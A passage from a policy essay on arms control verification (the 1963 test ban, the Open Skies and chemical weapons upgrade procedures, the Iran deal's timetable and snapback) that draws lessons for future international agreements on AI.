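Schmalberger reports that fallout reaching the ground peaked in 1963, as debris from the heavy testing of 1961 and 1962 came down, and then declined rapidly. United Nations scientists estimated the average person's dose from fallout in the peak year at a little over 0.1 millisieverts, roughly a twentieth of the natural yearly dose. By 2000 it was about 0.005 millisieverts. The treaty doesn't explain the whole decline, because France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, and fallout declined further when they stopped.

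Kennedy told reporters at *The President's News Conference* (1963) that more than 90 governments had signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty by 12 September 1963. The Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* puts the later total at 116. France and China never signed. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and carried out 22 more atmospheric tests, and Burr and Montford count 50 French atmospheric tests in the Pacific.

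The debris clause caused the most trouble between the original parties. On 15 January 1965 a Soviet underground test leaked, and American monitors collected the debris in the Far East. The Soviet government denied that any had crossed the border. Similar leaks continued for years, including an American one in 1970 that reached Canada and led the US government to halt underground tests for six months. The two governments protested to each other privately and informally agreed not to publicise the leaks. Their sensors could show that debris had crossed a border, but without an agreed definition or a forum for complaints, the evidence did not settle whether anyone had broken the treaty.

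### Health measure or first step

In his *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), Kennedy called the treaty the first concrete result of 18 years of American effort to limit the nuclear arms race and hoped it would lead to more. Critics see it as a public health measure that made it politically easier to keep testing nuclear weapons, because voters stopped worrying about the tests once the fallout stopped.

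The next 14 years mostly support the critics. After the signing, the Soviet Union withdrew its offer of two or three inspections, the most intrusive access it had ever offered under a test ban. Nobody in Washington seriously tried to revive the full ban until Jimmy Carter became president in 1977. In 1971 an American official told a British diplomat that one purpose of the private protests about leaks was to get Moscow to contain its tests better and so reduce opposition to "all nuclear testing". Handling leaks quietly helped protect underground testing from the kind of public anger that had ended testing in the atmosphere.

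This doesn't show that the partial ban prevented a full one. No full ban was ready to sign in 1963, and the American military would have opposed one later whether or not fallout was in the news. In 1972 the Joint Chiefs still called underground tests a vital defence interest. Schmalberger makes the related point that verification sometimes served to hide a lack of political will during three decades of talks.

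The evidence that the treaty led to later agreements is weaker. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 repeats the promise in its preamble to seek an end to all tests. Six states tried to use the amendment clause to turn the partial ban into a full one, but the conference they secured in January 1991 reached no decision because the nuclear powers objected, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*. The full ban of 1996 owed more to the end of the Cold War and to the testing pauses several governments had declared by then. The stronger argument for the 1963 treaty is that it helped make atmospheric testing disreputable. France never signed it, but stopped testing in the atmosphere under pressure from its Pacific neighbours, protesters and the International Court of Justice.

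### Drawing the line

The lesson of the 1963 test ban is that a first limit should cover activities whose evidence reaches other countries without anyone's permission. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. This was a good boundary because where a bomb explodes largely determines what evidence escapes. In 1960 the United States had proposed also banning underground tests above a seismic magnitude of 4.75. That limit was harder to apply, since the same bomb shakes hard rock much more than soft rock.

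Leaving out underground tests also made the treaty easier to keep. A government could legally test a new warhead underground, so it had little reason to risk a secret explosion in the air. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, had made this point in 1962, when he advised that under an atmospheric ban the United States could keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. But the exemption also made the treaty a weak restraint on the arms race, because the laboratories moved their work underground. A limit on only the largest AI training runs would similarly encourage developers to shift to work the limit didn't cover.

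Both sides had suggested ways to reduce this drawback. In April 1959 Eisenhower proposed banning tests in the atmosphere up to a height of 50 kilometres and widening the ban through further negotiations. In November 1961 the Soviet Union proposed a ban in the three environments, together with an open-ended pause in underground testing while the parties developed a control system. The Soviet plan came close to a phased agreement in the modern sense. But the Soviet Union had broken a voluntary pause two months before, and the United States and Britain rejected the plan.

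Leaving an activity out of a treaty also favours whoever is best at it. McNamara told the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, that the 1963 treaty would leave the United States with nuclear technology the Soviets could never obtain. Newcomers could use the exemption for underground tests too. India, which had joined the treaty, tested its first nuclear device this way in May 1974.

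## Writing clauses that bring in later verification technology

The 1963 test ban left each government to improve its own sensors. Drafters who want more can include an upgrade clause, which obliges or allows the parties to adopt better verification methods later. Arms control texts contain five main kinds of upgrade clause, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Kind of clause | Example | Who decides on a new method | Can one party block it? | Ratification again? |
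|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to keep negotiating | Threshold Test Ban Treaty, Article I | The two governments | Yes | Yes |
| Duty to examine new methods | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, Article IV | All parties, at an amendment conference | Yes | Yes |
| Standing commission | Open Skies Treaty, Articles IV and X | A commission of all parties | Yes | No |
| Simplified procedure for technical changes | Chemical Weapons Convention, Article XV | All parties by staying silent, otherwise a conference | No, two-thirds can outvote it | No |
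| Advance consent to certified tools | Iran nuclear deal, Annex I, paragraph 67 | The IAEA | Not under the text | No |

### Promises to negotiate

In Article I of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to "continue their negotiations" towards ending all underground nuclear weapon tests. The promise has no date and does not mention verification. The two governments and Britain held talks on a full ban from 1977 to 1980 but reached no treaty. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty gained better ways of measuring explosions only through a new protocol in 1990, which the US Senate had to approve.

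The same treaty contains another promise to negotiate, and this one worked. Article III called for an agreement on nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* (1976), talks began in October 1974 and produced a text after six sessions over 18 months. The agreement gave each side information about the other's peaceful explosions and access to the sites.

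Both governments had reasons to finish the agreement on peaceful explosions. A bomb for digging a canal uses the same technology as a bomb for war, so without the agreement a country could have evaded the limit on weapon tests by calling a large test peaceful. The negotiators also had a deadline, because the 150-kiloton limit was due to start on 31 March 1976, and they finished that April. Article I's commitment to negotiate a full ban had no deadline, and neither government lost anything it already had when those talks failed.

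### A duty to examine new methods

Article IV, paragraph 11 of the *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) requires the parties to cooperate in improving verification and in examining "additional monitoring technologies", such as satellites and sensors for the electromagnetic pulse, the burst of radio energy from a nuclear explosion. The parties need to adopt these methods only "when agreed".

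Larger changes are harder to agree. The treaty organisation's staff can rewrite the operating manuals with the approval of its 51-state Executive Council. Moving a seismic station or changing the number of stations counts as a technical matter, which goes through if no party objects within 90 days. Adding a new monitoring technology requires a full amendment. A majority of the parties must vote for it, none may vote against it, and every state that voted for it must then ratify it. A government can therefore vote yes and still hold up the amendment for everybody by never ratifying it.

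A unanimity rule makes satellite monitoring very hard to add. Suppose each party has a 2 per cent chance of objecting to a proposal, independently of the others. With two parties, the proposal passes 96 per cent of the time. With 34 it passes about half the time, and with 150 only about 5 per cent of the time. Real objections aren't independent, and diplomats can sometimes resolve them with concessions, but unanimity still gets harder to reach as more parties join.

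Nobody has used these procedures, because a party can propose changes only after the treaty enters into force. The drafters also excluded the rules on on-site inspection from the quick procedure for technical changes.

New technology can still help verify compliance with the treaty without an upgrade. Any party may cite findings from its own satellites when it asks for an inspection, which needs 30 votes in the Council. A government can also have one of its own monitoring stations certified at its own expense, and the organisation then uses that station's data when a party asks for help clarifying a suspicious event. These provisions need no amendment, but the countries that own the equipment choose what to look for and what to share.

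### The Open Skies commission and the move to digital cameras

The *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992) allows its members to fly unarmed aircraft over one another's entire territory and photograph it. It entered into force in 2002 and came to have 34 members, including the United States and Russia. Article IV permits four kinds of sensor and limits the resolution of each, which is roughly the smallest gap at which two objects still look separate in the image. The limit is 30 centimetres for still and video cameras, 50 centimetres for infrared scanners, which record heat, and three metres for radar.

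The limit applies to the detail in the picture, so a sharper camera has to fly higher. The size of the smallest visible detail is roughly proportional to height. A camera that resolves 20 centimetres from 2,000 metres would therefore reach the 30-centimetre limit at 3,000 metres, and its crew may not use it any lower. The Open Skies Consultative Commission's *Decision Number Thirteen to the Treaty on Open Skies* (1994) gives the method for calculating this minimum height. Under this rule, a government can buy a sharper camera without seeing its neighbours in finer detail.

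The Open Skies Treaty's commission, on which every member sits, may add new kinds of sensor or improve the permitted ones. Article X provides that such changes "shall not be deemed to be amendments", so no parliament has to ratify them. But the commission acts by consensus, so any member can block a change by objecting. The commission could start work early because the signatories provisionally applied the articles that created it from 1992. It settled the altitude rule almost eight years before the treaty became binding.

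The drafters also delayed the use of more revealing equipment. Until the end of 2005, countries could use infrared scanners only with the consent of the country they were flying over. The technical rules took even longer. According to a document published by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which hosts the commission, the sensor experts were still completing their infrared decision at the start of 2007.

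The Open Skies Treaty specified black-and-white film, but aerial photographers were abandoning film for digital cameras. Experts took up the problem in 2006 and needed four years to agree, with most of the reservations coming from Russia, according to the Security and Human Rights Monitor's *Open Skies in turbulence* (2023). An American diplomatic cable, republished as Scoop's *Cablegate* (2008), described an agreement on digital photography as "still badly needed". By then, the working group's American chair had brought camera manufacturers into the meetings and circulated his own technical draft. In *Transition to the Digital Future*, Simmons (2010), as the group's chair, told a review conference in June 2010 that the group had taken all the key decisions.

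Each new camera still had to be certified. According to Brookings' *The case for open skies* (2016), the owner sends technical data on the aircraft and sensor to every member, then demonstrates how it takes, processes and copies the images, and lets other members' experts examine the equipment. Russia was the first to complete this process for a digital camera. The United States certified the camera on Russia's An-30B in June 2014, eight years after the experts took up the question, and TASS's *US certifies Russia's new surveillance equipment for Open Skies flights* reported that all 34 members had now done so.

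When Russia asked in 2016 to put a digital camera on a second type of aircraft, the Tu-154, two senior American officers objected before Congress. Lieutenant General Vincent Stewart, who ran the Defense Intelligence Agency, said digital techniques gave Russia "incredible foundational intelligence" on American bases, ports and infrastructure. State Department and Joint Chiefs officials replied that the camera was within the treaty's limits and added no new capability.

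Both claims could be true. The 30-centimetre limit on detail had not changed, but the Stimson Center noted that the camera recorded four bands of light, including near-infrared. A limit on detail does not restrict colour or how quickly analysts can search a digital file. The United States was also behind, and did not expect to finish its own digital cameras until late 2019. It had pressed for the change when Russia was hesitant, but became more cautious once Russia had the better camera.

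The objections did not stop the Tu-154, but the consensus rule let the United States object again two years later. On 11 September 2018 it refused to certify a third Russian aircraft, the Tu-214, although members had approved the plane's camera in 2016 for two other aircraft. *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty* (Reif, 2018) reports that the United States cast the only dissenting vote among the 23 participating countries and gave no explanation. It reversed its decision eight days later. Congress had meanwhile attached conditions to funding for the American digital cameras and for carrying out some of the commission's decisions. Even when an upgrade does not go through ratification, the legislature still has to fund it.

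The consensus rule did more harm in a dispute unrelated to cameras. Georgia refused to accept any distribution of flights for 2018 that included a Russian flight over its territory, and BITS (2018), a Berlin research group, reports that members held no flights that year as a result. The treaty has a default for such a deadlock, under which the previous year's distribution continues for the country in dispute, but it did not keep the flights going.

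The upgrade clause worked as written, though slowly. Members replaced an obsolete technology without amending the treaty, and they kept the limits on image detail. But they never added a new kind of sensor, although satellite companies were by then selling sharper pictures than the treaty allowed. The United States left in November 2020. It mainly blamed Russian limits on flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia's breakaway regions, but it also repeated the worry that Russia was using the flights to map infrastructure. Russia left a year later, and 32 members remain.

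Two-party treaties have had similar commissions. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (INF) and the 1991 START treaty on strategic weapons each set up a joint American and Soviet commission that could agree on measures to improve the treaty's "viability and effectiveness". The INF commission used this power in 1989 to agree on a detailed memorandum on inspection equipment and procedures. The commission was much less useful when the parties disagreed about compliance. It met in 2016 and 2017 to discuss a Russian missile that the United States considered illegal, but it did not resolve the dispute, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

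### Changes that pass unless somebody objects

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has the most practical procedure of the five. An ordinary amendment fails if a single party votes against it, but Article XV has a separate route for technical changes to the annexes, which contain the lists of chemicals and most of the inspection rules. The test-ban drafters later copied this route almost word for word.

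Any party can propose a technical change. The head of the convention's organisation has 60 days to evaluate it, and the Executive Council then has 90 days to recommend for or against. If the Council is in favour and no party objects within another 90 days, the change passes and takes effect 180 days later. Without an objection, the whole procedure takes up to 420 days. If a party does object, the proposal goes to the next conference of all the parties, where two-thirds can adopt it if they can't reach consensus, so an objection can delay the change and force a debate but can't by itself block the change permanently.

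In 1999 the parties used this route for a minor change, easing the rules on shipping tiny amounts of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, for medical tests. The important case came twenty years later, after attackers poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, with a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018. The convention bans the use of any poison as a weapon, but the Novichoks were not on its lists, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors may routinely check.

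The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these agents in October 2018, and Russia followed with its own list. Neither proposal passed by silence, so both went to the conference of November 2019, which adopted them by consensus in revised form. The additions took effect on 7 June 2020, about 20 months after the first proposal, and were the first since the convention entered into force in 1997.

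It probably helped that Russia, which Britain accused of the attack, got some of the chemicals it proposed onto the list. The subject also suited the procedure, because chemists can define a family of compounds precisely, which gives delegates a short text to debate. The change widened what inspectors cover but gave them no new instrument, so it is only indirect evidence about adopting new verification tools. As in the test ban, the drafters didn't let parties use the quick procedure to change the rules for the most intrusive checks, in this case challenge inspections, which one state can demand at short notice on another's territory.

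### Consent in advance

The Iran deal allows new verification technology without a further agreement. Paragraph 67 of Annex I, which the UN Security Council's *UNSC Res 2231* reproduces, commits Iran to let the IAEA use online enrichment measurement, electronic seals that report their own status, and "other IAEA approved and certified modern technologies" for 15 years or longer. The IAEA decides which technologies to approve, and Iran has no separate vote.

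The clause sped up the development of a tool that inspectors could also use elsewhere. Inspectors had been checking enrichment levels largely by sending samples to a laboratory, which is precise but slow. The IAEA already planned a device to measure enrichment continuously inside a plant, and it accelerated the work to meet the deal's requirement. It first used the device in Iran in January 2016, when the deal took effect, and planned to install it in other countries' centrifuge plants afterwards.

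However, the agreement already named this tool, so the case doesn't show that Iran would have accepted one that nobody had thought of in 2015. Advance consent removes a state's veto over each new tool, but the state can still end all of them at once. For example, Iran stopped applying the deal's extra monitoring provisions, including the one for this tool, in February 2021, almost three years after the United States left the deal.

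### Why governments resist, and what reassures them

A government that consents in advance to any future verification tool cannot know what the tool will reveal besides compliance. Coe and Vaynman's model, in which a state refuses access that would let its rival learn too much, applies to future sensors as much as to present inspectors. The country that leads in verification technology also gains more from each upgrade than the country that follows. And a legislature that ratified one level of access may object when diplomats raise it without asking it.

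One way drafters have made such consent less frightening is to limit what the monitor learns instead of which tool it uses, as the Open Skies limit on image detail does. A numerical limit like this is much easier to apply than a general phrase. Under Iran's nuclear deal, requests for access must be "kept to the minimum necessary" and must not aim at interfering with military activities, while the 1996 test ban requires inspection "in the least intrusive manner possible". Both sides can accept such wording and still disagree about every visit. But a numerical limit covers only the quantity it measures, as the dispute over Russia's cameras showed, so drafters need to ask what else a new instrument records.

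Certification tests allow the inspected country to examine a tool before anyone uses it on its territory. The Open Skies Treaty also requires sensors to be commercially available to all members, which stops a rich country from bringing secret equipment. The weakness of Open Skies certification is that it ends in a vote, so a government can reject a camera that has passed its measurements. A better clause would make approval automatic once the tool meets the agreed figures, or at least require a written reason for refusing. Under the treaty, a government that forbids a flight must already give written reasons within seven days.

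A right to object to a new verification tool within a fixed period works well when an objection leads to a vote. Without a vote, any party can block the tool by objecting in time. This is a serious difficulty for an agreement between two countries, because a vote would be tied whenever one of them objected, and the chemical weapons procedure would not bring in any tool that either opposed. The two could instead agree in advance on a test for new tools or let an outside body certify them.

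The second option has little precedent between rivals. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and found that 95 per cent of the mechanisms in two-party treaties used the parties' own inspectors. International inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as the parties' inspectors did, which suggests that they are better placed to bring in new instruments. But treaties with international inspectorates also tend to have more members, so we can't tell whether the inspectorate or the number of members explains the difference.

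Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so inspection rules for AI would need continuous revision. The chemical weapons procedure falls within that range, taking 14 months for an unopposed change and about 20 in the Novichok case, but Open Skies members needed eight years to approve a digital camera.

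## Setting dates for limits and monitoring

Drafters must decide when each limit and inspection right begins and ends, and how new verification methods will be introduced. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal, whose monitoring was scheduled to go from strong to weak, is the fullest example of an agreement built on such dates. It broke down before any of its main nuclear limits expired, so its history provides much evidence about triggers and penalties but little about what Iran would have done once the limits ended.

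### The timetable

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, and a bomb needs about 90 per cent. Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed. The deal capped the number of centrifuges, the level of enrichment and the amount of enriched uranium Iran could keep, and some caps lasted longer than others.

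The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), which the six powers, the EU and Iran agreed in Vienna, names five milestone days, and its *Annex V* lists what each side had to do on each. The table below leaves out Finalisation Day, 14 July 2015, when the negotiations ended. The dates of the other milestone days come from slides that a Council diplomat presented in the UN Security Council's *Implementation of Security Council Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2016) and again in 2017. The later dates follow from the Plan, which counts the duration of Iran's nuclear commitments from Implementation Day.

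| Date | What sets the date | What begins or ends |
|---|---|---|
| 18 October 2015, Adoption Day | 90 days after the Security Council endorsed the deal | The deal takes effect and both sides prepare |
| 16 January 2016, Implementation Day | The IAEA reports that Iran has taken the agreed first steps | UN sanctions end, and the EU and the United States lift their main nuclear sanctions. Iran begins applying the Additional Protocol provisionally |
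| 18 October 2023, Transition Day | Eight years after Adoption Day, or sooner if the IAEA concludes that all Iran's nuclear material is in peaceful use | The EU ends more sanctions, the United States seeks a law to end its own, and Iran seeks ratification of the Additional Protocol |
| 18 October 2025, Termination Day | Ten years after Adoption Day, unless UN sanctions have returned | Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, ends |
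| January 2026 | 10 years after Implementation Day | The cap of 5,060 basic (IR-1) centrifuges at Natanz ends |
| January 2031 | 15 years | The 3.67 per cent enrichment limit, the 300-kilogram stockpile limit and the ban on enriching at the underground Fordow plant end. So do inspectors' daily access to Natanz and the fast procedure for visiting other sites |
| January 2036 | 20 years | Surveillance of the main centrifuge parts ends |
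| January 2041 | 25 years | Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate ends |
| No end date | | The ban on work towards designing a bomb, and the Additional Protocol if Iran ratifies it |

The Additional Protocol is an agreement that gives the IAEA more information and wider access than its standard inspection agreement does, including access to places a state has not declared.

Some limits loosened before they ended. From July 2024 Iran could have tested up to 30 machines of each of two advanced models, the IR-6 and the IR-8. From the end of the eighth year it could have built up to 200 of each model a year without rotors, the spinning tubes inside a centrifuge, and after the tenth year, complete machines at the same rate. Iran could therefore have built as many as 2,000 complete advanced centrifuges in the five years before the enrichment limit ended, in addition to the 800 it could already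 have built without rotors. The rest of the programme in those years depended on Iran's own long-term enrichment plan, which it had to submit to the IAEA. The agency could share the plan with the other participants, but the plan was not part of the deal's text.

### Strong monitoring from the start

*Annex V* contains the most useful idea in the schedule for anyone planning to start with weak verification. Before any sanctions ended, Iran had to complete the arrangements that would let the IAEA carry out all the monitoring in the deal. This prevented Iran from getting sanctions relief and then negotiating for years about cameras and inspectors' visas.

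Once the deal was in operation, Iran had nine months to accept 130 to 150 approved inspectors. It also had to allow daily visits to Natanz and Fordow on request, continuous monitoring of the centrifuges it had taken out of use, and any newer instruments the IAEA certified.

Iran also accepted a deadline for disputes over access to undeclared sites. If inspectors suspected secret work somewhere, the IAEA would first ask Iran to explain. If the explanation did not satisfy the agency, it could request access, and the two sides then had 14 days to agree on a visit or another way of settling the matter. If they could not agree, the eight-member Joint Commission had up to seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had three days to do it. The procedure took at most 24 days from the request. The commission needed only five votes to decide, so the United States, Britain, France, Germany and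 the EU could together outvote Iran, Russia and China.

Monitoring was due to outlast the limits because a country building a secret enrichment plant would need a supply of uranium and centrifuges. If inspectors follow every shipment of ore concentrate to the conversion plant and count every rotor, the country has to hide a second supply chain as well as the enrichment plant. The two longest monitoring rights covered these supplies.

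### Snapback, step by step

The deal's penalty for a serious breach was snapback, the automatic return of the UN sanctions that had ended on Implementation Day. The deal sets out the first steps of the procedure, and the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* sets out the rest.

1. A participant that thinks another is breaking its commitments complains to the Joint Commission, which has 15 days to resolve the matter.
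2. If the commission fails, foreign ministers have another 15 days. A three-member advisory board may give a non-binding opinion in the same period.
3. The commission has up to five days to consider that opinion.
4. If the complainant still considers the breach "significant non-performance", it may stop carrying out its own commitments, notify the Security Council, or both.
5. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member has proposed one within ten days, the Council's president must.
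6. If the Council does not pass that resolution, the old sanctions return at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day, unless the complainant has reported that the problem is solved.

Without extensions, the procedure takes about 65 days. A Security Council resolution needs nine votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members, so Russia or China could have blocked new sanctions on Iran. Step 5 of snapback avoids this by having the Council vote on continuing the relief, so a single American, British or French veto is enough to bring the sanctions back.

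The design has weaknesses that matter for any agreement that copies it. Snapback restores either all six old resolutions or none, so it is poorly suited to small breaches. Iran had also said it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop complying, so using snapback would probably end the deal. Iran had no equivalent procedure for restoring sanctions relief if the United States broke its promise to lift sanctions. It could only complain and then stop complying.

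The drafters also let the penalty expire before the limits it enforced. Resolution 2231 was due to end in October 2025, three months before the centrifuge cap and more than five years before the limit on enrichment. After that, imposing UN sanctions for a breach would have required a new resolution, which Russia or China could veto.

The deal and the resolution also differ slightly on what a notification requires. The deal requires a state that notifies the Council to describe its efforts to exhaust the dispute process. The operative paragraph of the resolution requires only that a participant believes there has been a serious breach. Ten years later, governments argued over this difference.

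### The dispute over the sunsets

Israel, Saudi Arabia and many members of the US Congress opposed the deal, objecting mainly to its sunset clauses, which set end dates for its limits. They argued that the clauses only delayed Iran's path to a bomb and would then make it legal. They could cite the preface, in which Iran envisions "gradual evolution, at a reasonable pace" towards a commercial enrichment programme. Elsewhere the parties agree that successful implementation would lead to Iran's programme being treated like that of any other state without nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which binds such states, sets no numerical limit on enrichment. From 2031 Iran could therefore have run as many centrifuges as it liked, and enriched to any level, if it kept the uranium under inspection and in peaceful use.

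According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American group, the limits were meant to keep Iran's breakout time at a year or more. Breakout time is the time a country needs to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. It is far shorter for a country with thousands of advanced centrifuges, so the critics were mainly concerned with how much warning the world would have in 2032, regardless of what inspectors were allowed to see.

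Defenders replied that the monitoring outlasted the limits and that Iran's promise never to seek a nuclear weapon had no end date. They also thought end dates made agreement possible, because Iran would not accept a permanently lower status than other countries. The alternative to a deal with end dates was probably no deal.

I think the timetable only partly supports each side's claim. The strongest monitoring rights, daily access to Natanz and the 24-day procedure, were due to end in the same month as the enrichment limits. Monitoring of ore and centrifuge parts was to continue for another five or ten years. Wider access after 2031 depended on the Additional Protocol, and Iran had promised only to "seek" its ratification by parliament.

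Critics also overlook that a delay of 10 or 15 years has value if the alternative is no limit at all, and that other governments can use the time to negotiate a successor. But the deal gave Iran little reason to agree to one, because by 2031 most sanctions would have been gone for years and Iran could get looser limits by waiting.

### What happened to the schedule

The first phase went as planned. Iran completed its initial steps within three months of Adoption Day, and a 2017 United Nations report recorded that it was keeping to its limits of 5,060 centrifuges at Natanz and 3.67 per cent enrichment, and had no nuclear material at Fordow.

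In May 2018 Trump took the United States out of the deal, naming the sunsets among his objections. The schedule had made this easy, because the United States had lifted its statutory sanctions through presidential waivers and did not have to ask Congress for anything permanent until Transition Day in 2023. That date fell after two presidential elections, so the American law and the Iranian ratification, which would have made the bargain durable, were both left to later governments. Buisseret and Bernhardt's *Re-election and Renegotiation*, which models this kind of problem, lists the Iran deal among the agreements that a government's successors might not honour.

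Iran then went beyond the limits in stages, and in January 2020 France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the dispute process. Iran stopped carrying out its nuclear commitments altogether in February 2021, according to the Secretary-General's report in the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025). Inspectors could still work under Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement but lost the extra rights. Monitoring of ore concentrate ended after five of its planned 25 years.

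The IAEA later verified that Iran had enriched uranium to as much as 60 per cent and that its stockpile was nearly 50 times the limit. The agency gives the limit as 202.8 kilograms because it counts only the uranium in the permitted 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride gas. The stockpile was therefore about ten tonnes, most of it enriched to much less than 60 per cent.

The three European governments waited more than five years after starting the dispute process to trigger snapback. They notified the Security Council on 28 August 2025, two months after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The approaching expiry probably explains the timing, since the 30-day period had to end before 18 October.

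As Council president, South Korea tabled a draft that would have kept the sanctions on Iran lifted. It needed nine votes and received four on 19 September (Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). A week later, a Chinese and Russian attempt to extend the relief by six months also got four votes (UN Media, *UN / IRAN SANCTIONS VOTE*), so nobody had to use a veto in either vote. The sanctions returned on 27 September at 8 p.m. in New York, with 43 people and 78 organisations on the restored list (Iran Watch, 2025).

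The procedure worked as its drafters intended, but governments disagree about whether it restored the old sanctions. Iran argued that the Europeans had no standing to use it, because they had broken commitments of their own. Russia argued that the Joint Commission had never decided to start the dispute process in 2020. The Europeans answered that they had met the conditions in Resolution 2231, and they hold that the six old resolutions are back in force. China, Iran and Russia hold that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and took the whole matter off the Council's agenda. Because China and Russia are permanent members and regard the sanctions as void, enforcement is likely to have large gaps.

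Snapback did not bring inspectors back either. The IAEA had withdrawn them during the June 2025 attacks, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation (Vestnik Kavkaza, *Moscow, Tehran, Beijing name condition for IAEA operations resumption in Iran*). A second war began on 28 February 2026. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, and inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant but no other site, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. On 15 November Kazem Gharibabadi, Iran's deputy foreign minister, said in an interview that Iran would not allow access to the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and its conditions were met (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA*, 2026).

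The IAEA therefore can't say what has become of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which it last estimated on 13 June 2025. Enriched further, that would be enough for up to ten weapons. The agency also doesn't know exactly where a new enrichment plant at Isfahan is. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, when the attacks began. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that a failure to verify is not evidence that Iran has diverted anything.

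Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement has no expiry date, but inspectors still did not get into Natanz in 2026. A permanent right to inspect lasts only as long as the inspected state finds it worth honouring, so the length of a monitoring clause may matter less than its drafters hope.

### Dates or conditions

Most of the deal's steps were set by calendar date, and a few depended on somebody meeting a condition. Implementation Day depended on a condition, which worked well because Iran wanted the sanctions lifted and could take the required steps itself, and an outside body judged whether it had.

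Transition Day combined the two. It would arrive after eight years, or when the IAEA reached its "Broader Conclusion" that all Iran's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, whichever was earlier. Good behaviour could therefore bring the date forward, but it would arrive after eight years even if Iran behaved badly. If the wording had been "whichever was later", Transition Day would have required both the eight years and the IAEA's conclusion.

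| When the IAEA reaches its conclusion | Transition Day if "whichever is earlier" | Transition Day if "whichever is later" |
|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | Year 5 | Year 8 |
| Year 12 | Year 8 | Year 12 |
| Never | Year 8 | Never |

The IAEA never reached that conclusion, but the restrictions expired on schedule anyway. A UN Security Council notice confirms that those on listed people and organisations ended five and eight years after Adoption Day, and that the UN removed the list from its website. The last of them ended in October 2023, when Iran had been ignoring its nuclear commitments for more than two years. The Europeans could have prevented this only by triggering snapback and accepting the consequences.

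The "later" rule would have required Iran to trust that the IAEA would eventually reach a favourable conclusion and that no government would press the agency to delay. A state that fears the conclusion will never come may refuse to sign, or may sign and then stop trying to earn it.

In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos models states that don't know how an agreement will divide the gains between them but learn from experience. In her model, the more uncertain states are at the start, the more they benefit from an end date followed by renegotiation. They benefit less when noise, meaning variation in results, makes their experience hard to interpret. Her later article, *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, finds support in a random sample of agreements for the idea that states use end dates more when they face more uncertainty or dislike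 risk more, and less when end dates are more burdensome.

End dates are also common. In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos reports that most agreements in her sample have a finite duration, including just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80 per cent of the economic ones. She notes that this seems to contradict the usual view that states make promises credible by restricting their own future choices.

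The International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which gave each exporting country a quota, used this device. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers, whose harvests were growing, wanted room to expand. They settled on a short agreement with a renegotiation at the end, so they did not have to resolve the dispute permanently.

The Iran deal set end dates for its limits but did not require the parties to renegotiate them. Ministers were to meet every two years and could make changes only by consensus, and if they agreed on nothing, the limits lapsed. This outcome suited one side, whereas exporters under the coffee agreement had a reason to keep negotiating because they stood to lose their quotas if talks failed. After 2018, nobody could tell whether Iran's conduct reflected its intentions or its response to American sanctions, so the parties learned little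 about what a longer agreement would have needed.

An agreement that starts with weak verification needs triggers for adding monitoring. A fixed date can arrive before the monitoring instrument works. If the trigger is instead a condition, such as both sides certifying a new sensor, a side that doesn't want the sensor can delay it by withholding certification. Implementation Day in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal suggests a better arrangement, in which the state that must open up receives something it wants only when an outside body confirms that the monitoring is in place. A fixed end date for the first phase can also help, but only if the stalling state would be worse off when that phase lapses. If that state wants the limit to end, it has a reason to wait for the deadline.

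## Handling accusations of cheating while the protocol is missing

Under the Iran deal, sanctions relief had to wait until the monitoring was in place. By contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union observed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's 150-kiloton limit from 1976, 14 years before its verification rules became binding. During those years, each government questioned whether the other was cheating, and the American government voiced its doubts publicly.

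### Five weeks in Moscow

In May 1974, an American delegation flew to Moscow for what Washington called technical discussions. Ifft, its deputy head, recalls that the members expected to stay a few days, but they stayed five weeks and produced a treaty. He attributes the speed partly to informality, since scientists from either side could walk up to the blackboard during a formal meeting and argue their case. The negotiators also had a deadline, a summit between Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev planned for the start of July.

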